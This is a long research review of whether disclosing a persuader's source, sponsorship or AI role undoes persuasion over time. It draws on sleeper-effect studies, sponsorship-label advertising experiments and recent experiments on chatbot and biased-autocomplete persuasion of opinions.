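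In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Hovland and Weiss gave Yale students the same articles attributed to different sources. Each student read four articles, with the name of the author or periodical at the end of each. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students considered trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% considered trustworthy. The main results come from 61 students who gave their opinions before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later.

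Immediately after reading, opinions had moved towards the article in a net 23.0% of cases when the source was trusted and 6.6% when it was not. Four weeks later, the figures were 12.3% for trusted sources and 14.0% for distrusted ones. If the trusted-source results are used as a substitute for results with no source disclosed, naming a distrusted source undid about 71% of the persuasion at first and none of it after four weeks. This substitution is reasonable because *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, a meta-analysis (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004), found that messages from trusted sources were no more persuasive than messages with no source attached.

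However, the study was small and lacked a control group that read nothing, so opinions might have risen even without the articles. When Kumkale and Albarracín recalculated the later rise for each of the four topics, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.32 standard deviations, and chance could explain any one of the four rises. The names were also on the same page as the articles, so some students may have looked at them before reading.

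The two groups converged partly because the trusted sources lost influence and partly because the distrusted ones gained it. Psychologists later distinguished two kinds of sleeper effect. In a relative sleeper effect, the difference between the groups shrinks, which can happen even if nobody becomes more persuaded. In an absolute sleeper effect, people who received the discounting cue move toward the message's position over time, and move further than people who never saw the message. A relative effect is enough to show that a disclosure has worn off. If voters who learned about the campaign end up with the same opinions as voters who never did, the disclosure no longer makes a difference, even if support has fallen in both groups.

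Researchers who looked for the absolute effect mostly failed to find it. Gillig and Greenwald ran seven tests with 656 people in 1974 and found only the relative effect. A year earlier, two reviewers had concluded that the sleeper effect was so unreliable that researchers should assume it did not exist.

Gruder and colleagues replied in 1978 that most of these experiments could not have produced an absolute effect. They argued that this effect requires four conditions. The message must be persuasive by itself, and the discounting cue must cancel its effect completely. People must then stop connecting the cue with the message, while the message still has some influence.

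Their results illustrate why the second condition matters. In one experiment, a note declaring an article against the four-day working week false almost completely cancelled the article's effect, and agreement with the article later rose by 0.44 standard deviations. A second article, about a law on turning at red lights, still moved people by 0.33 standard deviations despite the note, and agreement with it did not rise later. Belief cannot rebound from a disclosure that never lowered it, as with the late descriptions in the water story.

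### When persuasion rebounds

Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues (1988) ran 17 experiments, reported in *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects*, to find out what reliably produces the absolute effect. In the first 16, 478 people read short messages about products or policies on a computer and gave their opinions up to 20 screens later. The first four named either the manufacturer or the magazine *Consumer Reports* as the source before each product review, and produced only the relative effect. The team then tried naming the source afterwards. Across the 16 experiments, opinions rose slightly over time only in the tests that put the cue after the message, rather than before or alongside it.

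Timing alone was not sufficient, since several of the rises disappeared when the team repeated the experiment. The effect was more reliable when participants first picked out the message's important arguments, then received the discounting cue, and then immediately rated how trustworthy the source was, before giving their own opinion. Picking out the arguments strengthens the message, and rating the source strengthens the cue. Voters are not asked to do either, so the effect may be weaker outside the laboratory.

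The seventeenth experiment repeated Gruder's study over six weeks. Students read a 1,000-word article against the four-day week, and some also saw a note in which the magazine's editor said new research had shown the article's conclusion to be false. Six weeks later, interviewers reached 294 of the 400 students by phone for what appeared to be an unrelated university survey.

Students who read the note after the article at first held opinions close to those of students who had not read the article, but their agreement later rose by 0.30 standard deviations. Those who read the note before the article were moderately persuaded at first, and their agreement later fell by a statistically negligible 0.08. Only 8.4% of the students could report what the note said.

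On the first day, the late note worked better than the early one. An experimenter who measured beliefs only that day would have recommended putting such notes at the end, without seeing that their effect wears off. This does not contradict the water story, because the editor's note was a retraction and not just information about a source.

Kumkale and Albarracín pooled 72 sets of results, including 12 of these experiments. On average, agreement with a message rose by 0.08 standard deviations over time among people who had received a discounting cue, and by the same amount among people who had never seen the message. The overall effect was therefore only relative to messages from trusted sources, for which agreement fell by 0.21 to 0.23 standard deviations over the same period.

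The average doesn't show the large difference between early and late cues. The table shows the change in agreement, in standard deviations, among people who received a discounting cue.

| | Cue before the message | Cue after the message |
|---|---|---|
| Message shown once | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Message repeated | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| Topic with few consequences for readers | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| Topic with direct consequences for readers | −0.06 | 0.26 |
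| Readers knew little or a moderate amount about it | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| Readers knew a lot about it | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Only the three values of 0.24 and above are statistically distinguishable from zero. They average 0.25, which is about 0.17 more than the rise among people who saw no message. That difference is roughly four points on a 100-point scale where opinions have a standard deviation of 25.

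People in those three groups had the most opportunity or reason to think about the arguments. Someone who works through an argument remembers more of it, so more of its influence remains when the cue fades. This suggests that people who debate a topic with a chatbot for ten minutes are more likely to show a rebound than people who glance at a leaflet.

The evidence for this pattern is fairly narrow. Nine of the ten data sets behind the 0.26 figure come from Gruder's experiments and the six-week replication, and eight of those nine used the article on the four-day week. That article may have been unusually memorable. Kumkale and Albarracín checked that their conclusions did not depend on the experiments by Pratkanis and colleagues, but they do not report a similar check for Gruder's.

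The kind of cue people received matters even more for late disclosure. Agreement rose by 0.22 standard deviations after disclaimers, which told readers that the message was false. It rose by only 0.09 when a distrusted source was named after the message. That rise has a margin of error that includes zero, and it is about the same as the rise among people who saw no message. Most of the data sets on sources named afterwards also come from the computer sessions, where the delay was less than an hour. The best evidence of a rebound over weeks therefore concerns retractions, and there is little direct evidence about disclosing a source late.

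Later research offers some support for the idea that information about a message's source or accuracy loses influence over time. In *Source memory for advertisements*, participants found product claims less credible when a label identified them as advertising than when it attributed them to an independent test. The labels made much less difference when participants rated the claims again later. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* found that warnings on fake news help briefly but that partisan bias returns with time. It also notes that people may see the same story again without the warning, for example when a friend sends it to them.

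But the effect of late information does not always fade so quickly. In the experiment by Brashier and colleagues, labels shown after a headline still improved people's judgments a week later. Advertising researchers have also followed the effects of product-placement labels for weeks.

### Why a disclosure can wear off before the message does

All three explanations for the sleeper effect are based on memory. According to the forgetting hypothesis, people forget who the source was sooner than they forget what it said. Hovland and Weiss gave up this idea when they found that, after four weeks, more than half of their students could still name the distrusted sources. They proposed instead that people remember both the message and the source but stop connecting them, which is known as the dissociation hypothesis. A student asked about atomic submarines may recall the arguments without thinking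 of *Pravda*, yet name *Pravda* at once if asked who wrote the article. This hypothesis resembles the retrieval-failure account of why retracted claims persist.

Pratkanis and colleagues objected that dissociation does not explain why timing matters. If the link between a source and a message weakens by itself, it should do so whether people learned of the source before or after the message. They proposed differential decay instead, in which a message and a later cue about its source have opposing effects that fade separately, and the cue's effect fades faster. A cue that comes first makes people read more critically. Their doubts then become part of what they remember about the message, so there is no separate effect to fade.

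Memory tests have not settled whether people forget the cue or remember it but stop connecting it with the message (dissociation). In the 11 data sets that reported how many people remembered the cue, Kumkale and Albarracín found that agreement rose less when more people remembered it. That is consistent with both explanations, since a person who cannot recall an editor's note unprompted might still recognise it. The distinction affects how well a brief reminder would work, because someone who has forgotten the disclosure would need to hear it again in full.

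Differential decay can be written as a simple equation:

A(t) = M(t) − C(t)

Here A is the remaining persuasion after t weeks, M is the effect of the message and C is the amount the disclosure takes away. Suppose a chat raises support for the bus lanes by 10 points, and this effect halves every eight weeks. Learning who ran the chatbot takes away 9 points, but that effect halves every two weeks:

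M(t) = 10 × 2^(−t/8)

C(t) = 9 × 2^(−t/2)

The share undone is then C divided by M.

| Weeks after disclosure | Message effect | Disclosure effect | Remaining persuasion | Share undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 0.04 | 2.5 | 0.01 |

Persuasion peaks at about 4.9 points after five weeks and then declines, because by then the message's effect is shrinking by more each week than the disclosure's. A survey on the first day would show that the disclosure had undone 90% of the persuasion, but by a vote eight weeks later it would be undoing 11%.

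In this model, persuasion rebounds if the disclosure initially removes more than a quarter of the message's effect, because the disclosure's own effect fades four times as fast. If it removes just 2 of the 10 points, persuasion falls steadily, from 8 points to about 6.6 after four weeks. There is no sleeper effect in this case, yet the share of the message's effect that the disclosure undoes drops from 0.20 to 0.07. A disclosure can therefore wear off without a rebound, and detecting this requires a comparison with people who never received it.

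Kumkale and Albarracín's results fit this part of the model. Across 26 data sets, the later rise in persuasion was about 0.05 standard deviations smaller for each additional 0.1 standard deviations that remained after the cue. Some of this may be a statistical artefact, as they acknowledge. A group that scores low by chance on the first measurement will tend to score higher on the next.

The model also assumes that the disclosure doesn't change the message's own effect. That would be wrong for a voter who learns who ran the chatbot, reconsiders its arguments, and decides that some of them were bad. Her opinion of those arguments could stay low after she stops thinking about the campaign. The two half-lives are also invented. No experiment has measured how fast the effect of a late AI disclosure fades, though several have measured how long AI persuasion lasts without one.

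### How long AI persuasion lasts

The first prominent result suggested that persuasion by AI barely fades. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it for about eight minutes. Their belief fell by 16.8 points more on a 100-point scale than that of a control group who discussed something else with the AI. It had not changed significantly from its level just after the conversation when measured again ten days and two months later. Participants knew from the start that they were talking to an AI, so the study did not test late disclosure, but it shows that people can know this and still change their minds for at least two months.

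Changes in political opinion have proved less durable. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. The subject may explain the difference. The conspiracy chatbot answered the particular evidence each person had offered, which they may seldom hear again, whereas people continually hear new arguments about government policy.

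Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the longest follow-up, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants discussed UK policies with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and 2,782 of them answered the same questions again five to ten months later. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero.

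These results suggest that most of the persuasive effect disappears early and a small remainder lasts much longer, which does not fit a constant half-life like the one in the model. If the effect kept shrinking to about 40% of its size every month, only about 1% would be left after five months, but about 14% of the AI's effect remained after a median of ten months. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different AI models and issues.

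About 85% of the AI's effect on political opinions faded with time alone, so a disclosure after ten months would have little left to undo.

The results of an action can last after the persuasion that led to it has faded. In another of the team's experiments, talking to the AI raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus. When participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave, but the charity still had the original donations.

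Experiments on moral judgments have found effects that last at least two weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) followed 47 people for 14 to 16 days. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people who had talked to an AI that favoured following moral rules lost part of the resulting shift within two weeks. Those who had talked to an AI that favoured the best overall outcome showed no significant loss, but with only about 64 people in that group, the study could easily have missed a modest one.

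Experiments that measure beliefs again weeks later are still uncommon. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of conversations in which people discussed the same topic with an AI over four weeks, notes that existing studies often measure opinions only right after a single conversation. Searches of research on how long AI persuasion lasts found no experiment that revealed an AI's role after the conversation and then followed people for weeks.

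An experiment testing whether disclosure still reduces persuasion weeks later would need to be large. If an AI moves opinions by 12.9 points and 40% of that remains after a month, about 5 points are left. A disclosure that still undid a quarter of this would move opinions back by 1.25 points. If individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, the experiment would need about 4,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. After ten months, with only 1.9 points of persuasion left, it would need more than 25,000 in each group.

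## Advertising experiments on revealing a sponsor

In advertising experiments, unlike in the water story, people learn that someone paid for the message. Companies pay to have their products appear in television shows and blog posts that look like ordinary entertainment or advice, and researchers have tested the effect of labels that disclose this payment before, during or after the show or post. Most of these experiments measure how much people like the brand, which is easier to change than an opinion about bus lanes but harder to interpret.

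### Two ways a label could work

Friestad and Wright's (1994) persuasion knowledge model has guided much of this research. In this model, people learn over their lives how others try to influence them, and they draw on this persuasion knowledge once they recognise an attempt. Boerman, Tessitore and Müller (2021) explain in *Long-term effects of brand placement disclosure on persuasion knowledge and brand responses* that recognising the attempt changes the meaning of what people are watching. When an office worker in a comedy takes a cereal bar from a cupboard, viewers see it as just part of the plot until they realise it is advertising.

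According to the model, a viewer who notices the label will recognise the scene as advertising, watch it more critically, and so end up liking the brand less.

Viewers often don't notice or remember labels that disclose a sponsor. *Informing Consumers about 'Hidden' Advertising* (Boerman and van Reijmersdal, 2016) reviewed television and film experiments in which between 16% and 76% of participants could remember the label they had been shown. In an eye-tracking experiment, only 8% looked at a "PP" logo (for "product placement"), while 88% looked at a written notice. Boerman's dissertation, *This program contains product placement* (2014), concluded that a label can affect viewers only if they are aware of it.

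A sponsorship label adds nothing if people have already recognised the advertising. In *This post is sponsored*, an experiment with Facebook posts, the word "Sponsored" helped people recognise the advertising when a celebrity had shared the post but not when the brand had. People who recognised the celebrity's post as advertising trusted it less and were less inclined to pass it on.

The third step implies that a label should work best before or during a scene, because people can watch the scene critically only while it is playing.

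Wegener and Petty's flexible correction model describes a different process, which people can use even after the scene has ended. People who suspect that their judgment is biased estimate the direction and size of the bias and adjust for it. They can do this without rethinking what they saw, as long as they have a theory of how it affected them.

People cannot observe how much a scene has influenced them, so there is no particular reason to expect them to correct for it by the right amount. Suppose a product placement raises a viewer's rating of a phone from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale. If she learns of the payment and guesses that the placement raised her rating by half a point, she will lower it to 4.5, and the share undone is 0.5. If she guesses two points, she will lower it to 3, and the share undone is 2. If she thinks the clumsy advertising had put her off the phone, she may raise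 her rating.

Adjusting a judgment also seems to take effort. In *Brand placement disclosure effects on persuasion*, Janssen and colleagues had some viewers use up their self-control on an unrelated task. A label disclosing the brand placement made these viewers like the brand more and raised their intention to buy it, perhaps because it drew attention to the brand when they were too tired to resist.

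### Two experiments with opposite results

*Can disclosures lead consumers to resist covert persuasion?* (Campbell, Mohr and Verlegh, 2013) reports three experiments on subtle product placements. In the first, participants were asked to avoid being influenced. They corrected both their liking for the brand and their answers when asked to name brands. In the other two, a television show and a blog carried a sponsorship disclosure either before or after the content. The blog's notice said that firms sponsored some of the news on the site, and neither notice named the brand.

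*Covert product placements in TV shows increase consumers' memories and brand attitudes* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2013) reports that people who saw the late notice, after the show, liked the brand no more than when they had not seen the placement. The share undone was therefore about 1, although failing to detect a difference does not prove that the correction was exact. People who saw the early notice liked the brand as much as those who saw the placement with no notice, so the share undone was about 0.

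Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Neijens (2014), in *Effects of sponsorship disclosure timing on the processing of sponsored content*, found that a sponsorship label lowered liking for the brand when it appeared before or during the sponsored part of a television programme, but not when it appeared at the end of the programme. European rules ask broadcasters for a notice at both the start and the end.

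| | Campbell and colleagues, television experiment | Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Neijens |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "This show contains scenes with paid product placement" | "This program contains advertising by Alive Shoes" |
| Time on screen | 3 seconds | 3 or 6 seconds |
| Label before the placement | Liking unchanged | Liking lower |
| Label during the placement | Not tested | Liking lower |
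| Label after the placement | Liking lower | Liking unchanged |

Each result fits one of the two models. Campbell and colleagues think their participants adjusted their opinions afterwards, and that those warned in advance were too absorbed in the show to use the warning. Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Neijens think their participants used the warning to watch more critically, and that people do not criticise a programme once it has ended.

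Both experiments have weaknesses as tests of these explanations. Boerman, van Reijmersdal and Neijens report an indirect drop in liking. The label made viewers more likely to recognise the advertising, those who recognised it watched more critically, and those who watched more critically liked the brand less. But the experimenters controlled only the label. Someone who already disliked the shoes might also report having watched the scene critically, so the evidence for the last step is weaker than for the first. Their comparison of viewers who saw the label with those who didn't also cannot show what share of the persuasion was undone.

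Participants in the research by Campbell and colleagues may have changed their answers more than their minds. The researchers asked people to list the brands that came to mind in a product category. A notice made people less likely to list the placed brand, whether the notice came early or late. But when asked which brands had appeared in the show, viewers with a notice remembered the brand as well as viewers without one, so they had not forgotten it. They apparently left it off the list because they suspected that the placement had brought it to mind. This is good evidence for deliberate correction, but someone who leaves a brand off a list in an experiment may still think of it first in a shop. Participants' ratings of how much they liked the brand could have the same problem.

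### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Boerman and van Reijmersdal suggest that the wording explains the conflict. Viewers who read the name Alive Shoes in advance know what to look for, while viewers warned about unspecified product placement would have to stay alert throughout the show. After the show, even a general notice may make viewers realise what a particular scene was for.

This explains why the early notice failed in one experiment and worked in the other, but not why a late label that named the brand had no effect when a vaguer one worked. Naming the brand should make it easier to correct one's opinion of that brand. Their review also includes an experiment in which the general notice "This program contains product placement", shown for six seconds at the start, lowered liking for the brand through the attention viewers paid to it. Time on screen may therefore matter more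 than the name. In another experiment in the review, a six-second label lowered liking and a three-second one did not. The early television notice used by Campbell and colleagues lasted three seconds, but so did the late one, which worked.

Attention to the label does not resolve the conflict either. In the experiments by Campbell and colleagues, 76% of people remembered the notice, while in two other experiments by Boerman's team, 48% remembered the label naming the advertiser. This difference could help explain why late disclosure worked only for Campbell's team. But Boerman's team also found that viewers remembered a label in the middle or at the end of a programme better than one at the beginning. If attention determined whether disclosure worked, their late label should have worked better than the early one.

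The placements may have differed. Campbell and colleagues used subtle ones that made people like the brand more, so a late notice told viewers something new, and they had a more favorable opinion to correct. Viewers who had already spotted the shoe advertising would have learned little from a label at the end. An early label could still have made them watch more critically and think less of the shoes, even if the placement had never raised their opinion. This would explain the different results better than the wording does, but testing it would require an experiment that varied both how obvious the placement was and when the label appeared.

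The delay before measurement probably matters too. Late labels have an advantage when researchers question participants straight afterwards, because the label is the last thing participants read. The late correction that Campbell and colleagues found could fade, as the effect of the late editor's note did in the six-week experiment by Pratkanis and colleagues. Recency is clearly not enough, though, since the late label naming Alive Shoes was also recent.

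In a third experiment, the timing of the sponsorship notice made no difference. Yeh (2019), in *The Effects of Disclosure Timing and Information Sidedness on Product Attitude*, recruited 199 people through a Taiwanese bulletin board. They imagined choosing a backpack as a farewell gift for their best friend, then read a blog post about an invented brand. Some versions of the post had a sponsorship notice at the beginning or the end, and some mentioned the backpack's drawbacks as well as its strengths. The table gives average ratings of the backpack from 1 to 7.

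| | No notice | Notice at the start | Notice at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post with praise only | 5.58 | 3.81 | 3.57 |
| Post that also mentioned drawbacks | 5.38 | 4.13 | 4.20 |

These are large drops, and they allow a rough check for over-correction. Nobody had heard of the brand before, so a neutral rating of 4 is a plausible guess at how people would have rated it without reading the post. On that assumption, the post with only praise raised ratings by 1.58 points and the late notice lowered them by 2.01, so the share undone was about 1.3. For the post that admitted drawbacks, the share was about 0.9. Readers may have punished one-sided praise by more than it had influenced them, but the over-correction could disappear with a different baseline.

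Yeh also removed 34 people who answered wrongly about whether or where they had seen a notice, leaving 165. Of those removed, 17 had been given the notice at the start and 11 at the end. The results therefore describe people who had read and remembered the notices. Both notices would have had less effect on ordinary readers, who often miss them. Yeh explains the lack of a timing difference by saying that Taiwanese readers see so many sponsored posts that a notice makes them suspicious wherever it appears.

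### The average across experiments

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled 473 results from 57 datasets. On average, labelling content as sponsored lowered liking for the brand by about 0.22 standard deviations and the credibility of the message or its source by about 0.27, compared with no label. The effects differed greatly depending on when the label appeared. The table converts the paper's correlations into standard deviations, assuming groups of equal size, and gives the number of results in brackets.

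| Label appeared | Liking for the brand | Credibility | Understanding of persuasive intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the content | −0.11 (56) | −0.12 (28) | 0.46 (42) |
| During the content | 0.10 (16) | 0.01 (39) | 0.58 (16) |
| After the content | −0.74 (17) | −0.93 (15) | 0.58 (5) |

On average, late labels lowered liking and credibility far more than early ones. This supports Campbell and colleagues, but is the opposite of what both O'Keefe, and Hey and colleagues, found when they named a source late. Perhaps a hidden payment is a stronger reason for doubt than a poor record. People who find out late may also feel cheated and give lower ratings as a result.

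The difference may still be smaller than it looks. Eisend and colleagues compared late labels in some experiments with early labels in others, and those experiments also differed in their products, media and participants. The 17 late results on liking came from fewer than 17 experiments, since the average data set supplied between two and three such results. The effect on liking also shrank by about 0.044 per year on the correlation scale. The gap between late labels and all others was 0.30 on that scale, so if the late-label experiments were on average seven years older, their age alone would explain the gap. The real age difference is probably smaller, but it could account for part of the gap.

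The last column of the table shows that people understood the persuasive intent about equally well whenever the label came, although only five results concern late labels. This also goes against Eisend and colleagues' expectation that late labels would lower liking by making people more aware of persuasion. If late labels do lower liking more, it seems to be because people react differently to the same knowledge.

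The content of a label matters as well as its timing. In Eisend and colleagues' statistical model of how disclosure works, recognising content as advertising helped people remember the brand but had no clear effect on how much they liked it. Liking fell when people understood that the content was meant to influence them. In van Reijmersdal's *Disclosing Brand Placements in Movies* (2016), viewers of a film clip disliked the product placement more when a notice stated that the advertising for Dr. Pepper was "created to influence your buying behaviour". A notice that only identified it as advertising had no such effect. Disclosing intent therefore seems to have a stronger effect than disclosing sponsorship, even where the purpose of paying seems obvious.

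Labels do not always reduce trust. In a blog experiment by Carr and Hayes, described by Boerman and van Reijmersdal, a camera review ended with a notice that Canon had given the blogger a camera and paid for every mention. Readers found that blogger more credible than one who disclosed nothing. They found a blogger who claimed to have received no benefit less credible, perhaps because the statement made them wonder about sponsorship when they otherwise would not have.

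### Two to three weeks later

All of these experiments measured reactions soon after the content, but Boerman, Tessitore and Müller tested whether the effects of a label last. They showed 208 people, mostly British, five minutes of the comedy series *Crazy Ex-Girlfriend*, in which two colleagues argue about whether LUNA Bars are only for women. Half of the versions opened with a six-second notice that the programme contained advertising for LUNA Bars. The study shows which effects of a sponsorship disclosure last, but the label came first, so the study did not test late disclosure.

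The table compares participants who answered questions immediately with others who answered only after two to three weeks. Recognition of advertising and liking for the brand are both on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Immediately, no label | Immediately, label | Weeks later, no label | Weeks later, label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised advertising | 3.96 | 5.77 | 2.72 | 4.35 |
| Remembered the brand | 90% | 86% | 37% | 58% |
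| Liking for the brand | 4.20 | 4.27 | 4.31 | 4.38 |

The label helped people recognise the advertising. It still helped about as much several weeks later, even though the share of those who had seen the label who could pick it out from a list had fallen from 71% to 43%.

But the label had no detectable effect on liking for the brand, scepticism about the placement or intention to buy, either immediately or later. Without an initial drop in liking, the study could not test for a sleeper effect. The advertiser may have benefited, since more people remembered the brand. The result does not contradict the meta-analysis, because with about 50 people in each group, the immediate comparison could easily have missed a drop of 0.22 standard deviations. The study also had no group that watched the comedy without the cereal bar, so the placement may never have made people like the brand more.

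The study also accidentally included something close to a late disclosure. Some people who had seen no label answered the full questionnaire immediately after the clip, and learned from it that the programme had shown LUNA Bars. They also had to rate how honest that was. When these people returned weeks later, their recognition of the advertising had risen from 3.96 to 5.60. Their liking for the brand did not change detectably, so finding out afterwards that they had probably watched an advertisement apparently did not turn them against it.

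### From brands to public questions

In these product placement experiments, the sponsor is also the thing people are asked to judge. When viewers learn that Alive Shoes paid for a scene and then rate Alive Shoes lower, they may be removing the influence of the scene, or they may think less of a company that hides its advertising. The rating cannot distinguish the two, so part of the large effect of late labels on brand liking may be a change in what people think of the source. The bus lane campaign is different, because our voter can resent the campaign for using a chatbot and still think the lanes are a good idea.

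Dekker and van Reijmersdal came closer to measuring belief in an experiment with a clip of Oprah Winfrey's television show. They asked viewers whether they accepted Winfrey's claims about a Samsung product and how much they liked the brand. One notice at the start of the sponsored part warned that Samsung was trying to influence viewers and that the view was therefore one-sided. Overall, the notice changed neither liking nor acceptance of the claims. It lowered acceptance only among viewers who did not find Winfrey very credible to begin with. If the same happens in politics, a disclosure will have the least effect on the people who most trust the speaker.

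Some companies supply television stations with finished video segments that look like the stations' own reporting. Nelson and Park showed participants one of these segments and told them afterwards that it was commercial, which lowered the story's credibility. In their second study, a one-second notice at the end named the company that had provided the video. Only 19% of participants could recall a label, and they found the story more credible than the others did, apparently because they were relieved that the company had supplied the material free of charge. Credibility is closer to belief than liking is, but a viewer can find a news story less credible and still remember and use its claims.

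The brand experiments also provide little evidence about behaviour. In the meta-analysis, labels had no significant effect on people's intentions, such as buying the product, with an average effect of about −0.05 standard deviations across 66 results. The effect of late labels did not differ significantly from that of other labels. So people can like a brand less after a disclosure without being noticeably less inclined to buy it.

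Liking for a brand is probably also easier to correct than a political opinion. A viewer who likes a phone slightly more after seeing it in a scene can lower her rating of it without rethinking anything else. If a chatbot has given her four reasons to support bus lanes, she has to decide which of them still hold. In the flexible correction model, people adjust their judgments by how much they think they were influenced, but someone convinced by an argument may not feel influenced at all. The complete correction that Campbell and colleagues found for subtle product placements may therefore be close to the best that late disclosure can achieve.

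Disclosure might work better on public questions than in advertising, but the reason to expect this comes from research on warnings given before the message. Boerman, Tessitore and Müller cite earlier studies in which such warnings produced resistance only on topics people cared about, and few people care deeply about cereal bars. People warned in advance could prepare to defend an opinion they already held. A voter who learns the next day that a chatbot persuaded her about bus lanes may care just as much about the topic, but by then she would be defending the opinion the chatbot gave her.

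## Experiments that reveal an AI's influence after the fact

In a few recent experiments, people were in roughly our voter's position. An AI influenced them, or they believed it had written what they read, and researchers told them about it only afterwards. Each team then asked at least one more question, but the questions differed between teams. One team asked for opinions on political issues, another offered a dollar in exchange for a book, and others asked what people now thought of an author, an adviser or a government agency. Only the question about political opinions can show whether a belief returned to what it had been.

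### A writing assistant with a slant

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) studied autocomplete, the feature that offers to finish a writer's sentence. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes their two experiments, with 2,582 participants in all. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the team had set up to favour testing, and could accept them with the tab key. Another group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

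Afterwards, everyone answered a survey that hid the question about testing among unrelated ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had written with the biased suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position than people who had written unaided. The list of arguments had a weaker effect.

The second experiment, with 1,097 people, tested disclosure. The team asked participants for their opinions, then weeks later assigned each of them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 made suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative, depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant answering whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view", and the AI continued that it should be, because it violates the constitutional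 ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who wrote with such suggestions moved towards the AI's position, while the views of those who wrote without them did not change.

Researchers told some participants about the AI autocomplete's bias before they wrote and others immediately after. Neither group's views shifted any less than those of people who weren't told. "Nothing helped," says Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

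Taken at face value, the results show that debriefing undid about 0% of the AI's influence. The design is also stronger than most in the earlier sections, because few participants would have remembered the exact answer they gave weeks before, and the team could compare debriefed writers with both writers who had no AI and writers who had the AI but no debriefing.

The result is good evidence that the debriefing did not undo most of the AI's effect on opinions, but weaker evidence that it did nothing. If each of the four groups had about 270 people, and changes in opinion had a standard deviation of 1 point, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a debriefing that undid about half of the shift, and could easily miss one that undid a quarter.

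The debriefing may also have given people little reason to reconsider. It revealed a bias, which can be accidental, but not who wanted to persuade them or why. *Science News* compares the team's warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr got a different result when they told people at the outset that a chatbot aimed to persuade them. This more pointed message cut the chatbot's effect by 6.8 points on a 100-point scale.

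Warning people in advance failed too, so telling them late does not seem to have been the main problem. Readers of the water story used information about a source only if they had it early, but people in the writing experiment apparently didn't use it at either time. This suggests that something about writing with an AI makes its influence hard to discount.

### Why one's own words are hard to discount

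Suppose the county invites comments on the bus lanes, and our voter writes hers with an assistant that the campaign has set up to favour the lanes. She starts a sentence about driving to work. The assistant suggests that the lanes would take cars off the road, so she rewords this and adds a story about her commute. If she learns the next day that the assistant was biased, she may struggle to tell what to disregard. She could attribute a chatbot's argument to the chatbot, but her comment mixes her own experience and wording with an idea that she may no longer recognise as the assistant's.

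The flexible correction model predicts little adjustment from people who do not feel influenced, so a person can accept that a tool was biased and still see nothing to correct. Most of the writers who had AI suggestions denied that the assistant had affected their thinking or their arguments, and about three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

Interviews with writers help explain this. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), 19 people watched replays of their AI-assisted writing sessions and described what they had been thinking. They had shifted from searching their memories for ideas to evaluating and elaborating on the AI's suggestions. Elaborating on a suggestion means supplying reasons and examples for it. Greitemeyer's participants had apparently done the same for a hypothesis that they kept believing after the paper behind it was retracted.

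Co-writing experiments found this kind of influence before anyone tested a disclosure. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had 1,506 people write a post on whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant that argued for one side. The assistant changed the opinions in the posts, which 500 independent judges assessed, and the opinions the writers gave in a later survey.

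Williams-Ceci told Dolan that writing something may change what people think for several reasons. One is cognitive dissonance, in which people feel uncomfortable about having written something they don't believe and can relieve the discomfort by coming to believe it. Another is self-perception, in which people infer their own opinions from what they have written, much as they would infer a stranger's. A third is biased scanning, in which writing for one side makes people think of that side's arguments more than the others.

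The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations, but a late disclosure should work differently under each. Under cognitive dissonance, learning of the AI's bias gives writers an excuse for what they wrote, but only after they have adjusted their opinions to fit it. Under self-perception, disclosure should work well, because an essay that an AI steered is a poor guide to what its author thinks. It would fail only if writers did not accept that the AI had steered them, and most of these writers did not accept it. Under biased scanning, learning that the suggestions were one-sided does not supply the missing arguments, so people would have to look for them.

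About 30% of participants in the first experiment accepted none of the suggested text, yet they too ended up closer to the AI's position, which is hard to explain by the act of writing alone. They may have put the suggestions into their own words, or reading them while composing a sentence may have been enough. The team did not measure opinions beforehand in that experiment, so some of these participants may also have favoured testing all along. The weaker effect of the list still suggests that reading the arguments is only part of the explanation.

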